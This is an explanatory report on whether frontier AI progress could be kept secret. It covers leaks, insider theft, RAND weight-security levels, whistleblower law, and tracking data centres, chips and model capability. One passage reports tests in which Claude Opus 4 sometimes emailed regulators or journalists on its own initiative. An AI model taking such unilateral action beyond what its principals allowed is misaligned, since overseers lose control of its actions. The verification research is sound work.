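Outsiders learned from the Mythos leak that the model existed, roughly what it was good at and how Anthropic planned to release it. They did not get its weights, its exact size or the methods behind it. The leak brought the news forward by only a few weeks, since Anthropic launched a limited release in April. A company preparing a product has drafts, images and early customers, any of which can reveal it. A model that a company never meant to sell would leave fewer such traces, so the leak is weaker evidence about whether that kind of model could be kept secret.

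Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that five days later Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the original code for Claude Code, its programming tool. It had meant to publish only the finished version. The code tells the model how to use other software, and competitors could learn from it. It also contained further signs of the unreleased model, from which one researcher inferred that Anthropic might sell a fast and a slow version. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of the tool in February 2025.

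An accident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have given away more about what unreleased models could do. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI developer had left an access key in public code. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for such keys, had warned the developer at the beginning of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone who found it could have tested the models themselves instead of relying on a company's description.

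Outsiders have also gained access to a model deliberately. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given to a contractor. Using the model did not give them its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

The public usually hears about accidental leaks quickly, because whoever finds the files has a reason to publish. Break-ins can stay secret for much longer. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal forum but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* first reported the break-in in July 2024, about 15 months later.

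### Spies and disgruntled employees

Employees can also take secrets to a rival. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). Ding had started copying the secrets well over a year before Google noticed. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

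In a newer case that has not come to trial, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 13 October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

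Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the newspaper that staff had been raising concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of the five people said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

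Methods are particularly hard to protect from insiders. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but an important idea about training may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways such ideas could leak. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of obtaining them through people, for example by talking to an employee at a party or a conference. The main defence the paper recommends is compartmentalisation, as in the Manhattan Project. Against the most capable states, this could extend to isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and conversations, and many researchers would probably rather work elsewhere than accept such conditions.

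According to the same study, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole two years of such improvements could therefore, in theory, get the same result with about an eighth of the compute. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the knowledge is tacit.

### RAND's five security levels

The American research organisation RAND produced the most widely used scale for how well a company protects its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, based on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

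| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, and a programme to detect insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
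| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

According to the press release from RAND (2024), the experts gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software of a company with only level 1 security. They gave the most capable states more than an 80% chance. These odds cover just one step of a theft.

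RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts thought that level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed on whether companies had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. A first detailed specification of level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026.

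On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the information came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's own claim, quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", since "most attackers" need not include the intelligence services of China or Russia. If the rating is right, these services could probably steal the weights if they made it a priority, and a determined insider might too.

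Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports. Anthropic called for more investment and for cooperation with the government, and OpenAI described security as one of its main priorities. Anthropic has also moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same story. Tighter security slows down research at companies that are racing each other.

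The *Financial Times* reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. That is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Model weights have already leaked without the involvement of spies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. Both companies had shared their models outside their own staff, so counting employees would have understated how many people could leak them.

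### If AI systems do the research

AI could reduce the number of people who need to know a company's secrets. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do most of the research and come to surpass humans in every important field. The essay argues that a very small team might direct thousands of AI workers, which would answer the usual objection that hundreds of staff would have to know and one of them would talk. A company can also record everything an AI system does, erase its memory and prevent it from leaving, which it could not do to human employees. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

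By Grimes's formula, cutting the number of people who know the secret from 5,000 to 50 makes exposure about a hundred times less likely over the same period if p stays the same, but p might well rise. The Mythos files leaked because of a setting in publishing software, which a smaller research team would not have prevented. AI tools can also help one insider find more, as the charges against the OpenAI engineer suggest. A member of a team of 50 would probably know much more of the secret than the average member of a staff of 5,000.

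The AI workers might also leak information. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent wrongdoing when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. This complicates the argument but doesn't refute it, because a company that wanted secrecy could withhold email access and try to train the behaviour away.

Money is a more serious obstacle. The essay gives a rough guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, within a much wider range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors can supply such sums, as they did when OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, but they were backing a company with famous products. A secretive company could keep selling its weaker models and use the best ones internally. This obstacle has grown since the essay appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic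 have both been planning to sell shares to the public. A company that does so has to describe its business in a prospectus, as Anthropic already has.

Besides revenue, customers may provide companies with data for training the next model, which would be a reason to keep releasing models close to their best. That reason would be weaker if AI systems could generate and grade their own tasks, and releasing a slightly older model might provide enough data anyway. One reader of the essay argued that the evidence so far is against secrecy, because companies have mostly hurried to release what they have.

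The AI Futures Project expects foreign spies to find out anyway. If they did, a government would have less reason to demand secrecy. But a company might still want to avoid alarming the public, provoking regulators or spurring on its competitors, and Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to tell any of them what it had learned.

### What a whistleblower needs

If an employee did decide to speak out, a post announcing that the intelligence explosion had started would probably not convince many people, according to the essay, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A report that a model had caused real harm might convince more. Readers of the essay suggested stronger evidence, such as records of a model doing research on its own, the research itself, or a large volume of internal correspondence about it.

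Hagen argues that Snowden's proof let him succeed where earlier whistleblowers on the NSA had failed. Klein had documents too, but they concerned AT&T's equipment in San Francisco, while Snowden's came from the NSA itself and covered whole programmes. To be believed, an employee of an AI company would probably need material that outsiders could check or that the company would have to confirm, as Anthropic did with the Mythos draft. Test scores alone would be easy to dispute without access to the model.

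The most convincing evidence is also the evidence companies have the strongest legal right to keep confidential. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it that May. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

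California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or company managers, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

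The Act also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who knows only that an internal model is far ahead of the public one may therefore have nothing to report. The employee would have more to report if the company had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which the Act prohibits.

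Federal law also allows employees who think a company has misled investors to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop them. This route matters more now that Anthropic has made statements about its AI progress in a prospectus. Under a 2016 law, people can disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover reports of serious dangers where no law had been broken.

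Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. The protection also covers contractors and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press. It probably does little for most employees of the leading American companies, because they work in the United States.

American whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report to officials. An employee who gave internal documents to a newspaper, as Snowden did, could lose their job and be sued over trade secrets. Officials may therefore learn of a hidden capability well before the public does, and they may have no duty to announce it. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports received each year.

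## Chips, buildings and power seen from outside

Outsiders can learn something about the scale of a company's AI work from its chips and the data centres that house and cool them, even if no employee talks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of the largest data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how the researchers find each site and estimate what is inside.

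### Finding and sizing a data centre

Researchers usually start the search with text rather than pictures, reading company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. Developers often make this harder by working through obscure holding companies. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a data vendor's account of its own tracking.

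A news report may give only a data centre's rough location. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because these looked like an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. The researchers also found some sites by accident, coming across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

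From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Analysts tell them apart by looking for the combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. The chips give off so much heat that they need these cooling units, which have fans on top and stand on the roof or beside the walls.

The backup generators usually burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the documents online. A permit lists the number of generators and the power of each, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the most power the site can draw, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower, so Epoch AI compares it with other evidence. Companies sometimes publish details themselves. In 2024 Crusoe, the developer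 of a huge site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, reported on the site's power capacity and number of chips.

Where such documents are missing, the researchers estimate power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity by identifying its type, counting and measuring its fans, and comparing it with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

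Other estimates have gone badly wrong. Epoch AI first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for its size, because its researchers had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Where Epoch had a reference value, its estimates came to between 77% and 118% of it. This test slightly favours Epoch's model, which had been adjusted using some of the same reference data. Epoch thinks four in five of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Using several independent sources can reduce the uncertainty. For the Abilene site, Epoch had six, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

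The last step is to work out how many chips that much power could run. Photographs of a finished building don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the opening date. For example, a Google site that opened in early 2026 probably contains Google's own recent chips.

A wrong guess about the chip type can matter more than an error in the power estimate. The three sites below are all in Epoch AI's database.

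| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Huawei's Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle draws more power than any other AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, but Colossus 2 does more computing. An analyst who assumed that Huawei's site held the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate the site's processing power by a factor of about 2.5.

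### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 130 MW of IT power and concludes that it is full of H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the surrounding servers and network equipment brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts, so the site can run

130,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW per chip = 100,000 chips

Estimates of the power used by the extra equipment vary. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total for 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, so 130 MW would support only about 87,000. With Epoch AI's default allowance for chips from makers other than Nvidia, 130 MW would support about 107,000.

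An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. If the chips achieve 40% of that rate for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about a thousand times the compute that trained GPT-3 and thirty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The true figure could be twice as high. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

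The calculation shows what the site could do in 90 days if its owner used all of it for one training run, but not whether the owner did so. The owner could use the same chips to train a new model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building would look the same from above in each case. Analysts had a similar problem with Biopreparat's fermenters.

The analyst may not know whose models the chips are running. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and which company uses which building is often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", although Google certainly owns the chips.

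Outsiders also can't tell from the total compute how good the resulting model would be. By the usual rule of thumb, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens, or one with 2.5 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Data quality and later reinforcement learning would also matter, and outsiders can't judge either from the building's appearance.

### Watching sites over time

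Repeated images of a site can show when it starts work, even in a country that publishes few documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs the history of the Chinese site in the table. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when coloured smears on the images showed that some of its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, a second building had cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane was still overhead, so the researchers judged that the building was not yet fully in use. In May they concluded that it was fully in use, partly because cars had appeared in front of it.

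The first building began operating twenty months after the land was cleared. Researchers who spot a site early can therefore often see new capacity coming well before anyone trains a model on it. Permits can give another year or two of notice, though companies change their plans. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Outsiders can also use satellite images to check whether a company is exaggerating its progress. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel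 structures", but its original plan to open the site by September 2025 was clearly unrealistic.

Aerial photographs sometimes show more equipment at a site than its permits allow. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre, but photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Someone had commissioned a flight to photograph the site, so the discovery depended on people already being suspicious. FAS concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown ones.

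Epoch AI's database covered just over a dozen sites when it launched in November 2025 and has since grown to 99. Epoch AI puts their combined capacity, including cooling, at 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. On 3 December 2026, its researchers estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

The missing half mostly reflects the limits of Epoch AI's coverage and methods, not secrecy. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it covers are in the United States. Many data centres below 100 MW attract no news coverage, and some local governments do not publish permits. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. These figures cannot rule out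 a secret site in the missing half.

### Counting the chips

Researchers can also estimate who bought the chips, which doesn't require finding any buildings but relies heavily on company accounts. Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and the average price of its chips. It then assigns the chips to owners, counting Google's and Amazon's own chips as theirs and Huawei's as China's.

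Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because Nvidia has many customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these ownership estimates, Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Financial analysts have estimated each one's share, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against what the customers say they spend. Analysts put Meta's share of that revenue at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was expanding its AI work.

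In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this data to examine how many chips could be hidden. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since the total and China's share of it match Epoch AI's figures for processing power. "Traced" here means estimated statistically, and nobody has followed that many chips to the racks where they sit.

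The other 4.5 million are not necessarily hidden. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.4 million to a mix of known and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the main kinds of owner in this mix: smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, one of those cloud companies, had 850 MW of data centres in operation by the end of 2025.

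Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A real one would probably be much smaller, because reaching that limit would require a single owner to hold all the untraced chips.

But the limit applies only to chips with no known owner, and a company can hide a project on chips it is known to have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Moving 100,000 of them to a secret project would use 2% of Google's stock and leave its recorded total unchanged. The ownership data does not include the chips' locations. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from chip accounting about whether an unknown organisation could be running a frontier programme,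 but very little about what a leading company is doing with its own chips.

The accounts also contain errors about as large as the remainder itself. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, according to its *Changelog*. Two weeks later, it added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which it had left out. It cites an outside estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 chips there in 2024 alone. That would be enough for the training run in the example above, but only if one buyer received them all.

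Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, which makes the total easier to estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But most of these companies also rent chips to others, so ownership doesn't show who uses them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented the first of its separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These estimates are closer to what outsiders want to know, but they cover whole companies and cannot reveal an individual training run.

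### How small a site can be

A government that had signed an agreement to limit AI development might build an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, ask how small such a site would have to be to go unnoticed. Their answer relies on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

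The likely reason is cooling. A data centre of about 10 MW typically has an array of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a large array next to it looks out of place. A 1 MW data centre uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

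The paper gives separate verdicts for four sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody is hiding the site | If someone is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Could stay hidden |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect, because the cooling looks ordinary | Harder still |
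| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Harder still |

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single open analysis. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose. The four missed sites are also a very small sample. A detection program that could find three in ten small sites would still miss all four about a quarter of the time.

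Electricity records have the same weakness at small sizes. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the country, some drawing up to 500 MW. An electricity company would notice a 10 MW customer but could not tell from the amount of power alone that it was running AI. At 0.1 MW, the customer would be one of millions. Some large AI sites now generate part of their own power, so their electricity bills may understate what they use.

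Combining the methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary might still use an unusually large amount of power. People who talk about what they know of a site could also fill some of the gaps, though a small site has fewer employees and attracts less attention from neighbours.

The evidence is thinnest on deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody has investigated it enough, and that they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague and colleagues judged data centres on the seabed less likely than underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, but they did not dismiss the risk.

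These limits matter more for governments than for the leading companies. A company that sells AI has little reason to hide a building, because outsiders can't tell what it runs in the buildings they know about.

### Proposals for finding undeclared sites

Most proposals for finding hidden data centres combine several weak signals with a right to inspect sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests using satellite, aerial and infrared images, news reports and social media posts to identify suspicious sites, which inspectors would then visit. Suppliers' records could also help, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. The paper also suggests checking the design of declared data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms full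 of extra chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put more effort into tracking chips than searching for buildings. Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and again when they reached a declared data centre. They would use cameras to check that the chips stayed there.

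Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would each send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near that server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would work, whereas physical inspections could begin immediately.

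Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that most focused more on controlling declared chips than on finding undeclared ones. They argue that detection would probably fail first as smaller sites became dangerous. If every new chip went to a monitored site, detection would matter only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those chips would still be a large exception, because the world already has the equivalent of more than 20 million H100s.

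All of this depends on governments agreeing to limits and letting inspectors in. Without such an agreement, outsiders have to rely on permits, photographs and company accounts.

### If training needs less compute, or fewer chips in one place

If better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in about four and a half. By then it could be done in a building that looks like a supermarket from above, instead of at a site that is hard to hide. Better chips would also fit the same processing power into a smaller building. Even without better methods, a developer could complete the original run on 10,000 H100s by taking 900 days instead of 90.

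The frontier would move in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for the same two years or so, the largest sites would have more than ten times their present capacity. A developer with a small hidden site could then reproduce today's best models but would struggle to match the best models of that time. Falling compute needs therefore weaken physical detection much more for abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping someone make a weapon, than for a secret programme trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

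Developers may also be able to divide one training run among many sites. The chips must exchange data throughout the run, which is slow over long distances, but researchers are finding ways to send less. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Each site would be below the size at which Clymer's program is known to work, and an analyst who found one would see only a small part of the project. An agreement that exempted small data centres would not cover the project.

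Splitting up a run does not reduce the number of chips someone has to buy, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. Chip factories are also much harder to hide than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think no secret factory could make frontier AI chips today. They expect that even if falling compute needs eventually made simpler chips good enough, a factory making them would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

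## Estimating capability from released models

Estimates of a company's chips and buildings don't show how good its models are. Tests of a released model give a better idea, but only of what the company had on or before the release date. To estimate what it has now, outsiders score many models on a common scale, fit a trend line and guess how far the company has moved along it since the release.

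### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A test that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore of little use for comparing the leading models of 2026.

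The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks together, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose models A and B took an easy mathematics test, and models B and C took a harder one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test was, so Epoch AI can compare A with C even though they never took the same test. The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers:

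expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a benchmark is.

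Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145 but worse at separating those far from it.

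Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% interval relative to those two. The index leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It uses only test results, not compute or release dates, so it does not share the errors of estimates based on chips and electricity.

A model that was far ahead at finding security flaws but ordinary at everything else could get an unremarkable score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because the index reduces capability to a single number. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four skills, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI.

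Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units, whereas a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer. A rise from 150 to 160 points may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 130 to 140, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale.

### Ability in hours of human work

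METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays people with relevant experience to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The shortest take a few seconds, such as answering a factual question about a programming language. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve to its successes and failures:

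chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 should complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 2.4 hours, and 23% of those that take 48 hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, calculated from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that this is more useful for deciding what to hand to an AI without checking its work.

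Time horizons rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's estimates of the doubling time have also fallen.

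| Estimate published | Models covered | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which still put the doubling time at about six and a half months over the whole period since 2019. The recent speed-up is therefore a change from the long-run trend, not just a better measurement of it.

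The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its better programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

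Equal multiples of human time also don't make tasks harder for AI by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The frontier passed through this easy stretch between 2023 and 2024 and has sped up since, so the easy stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration, and doubling times may understate the underlying improvement.

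The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, and companies have prioritised them.

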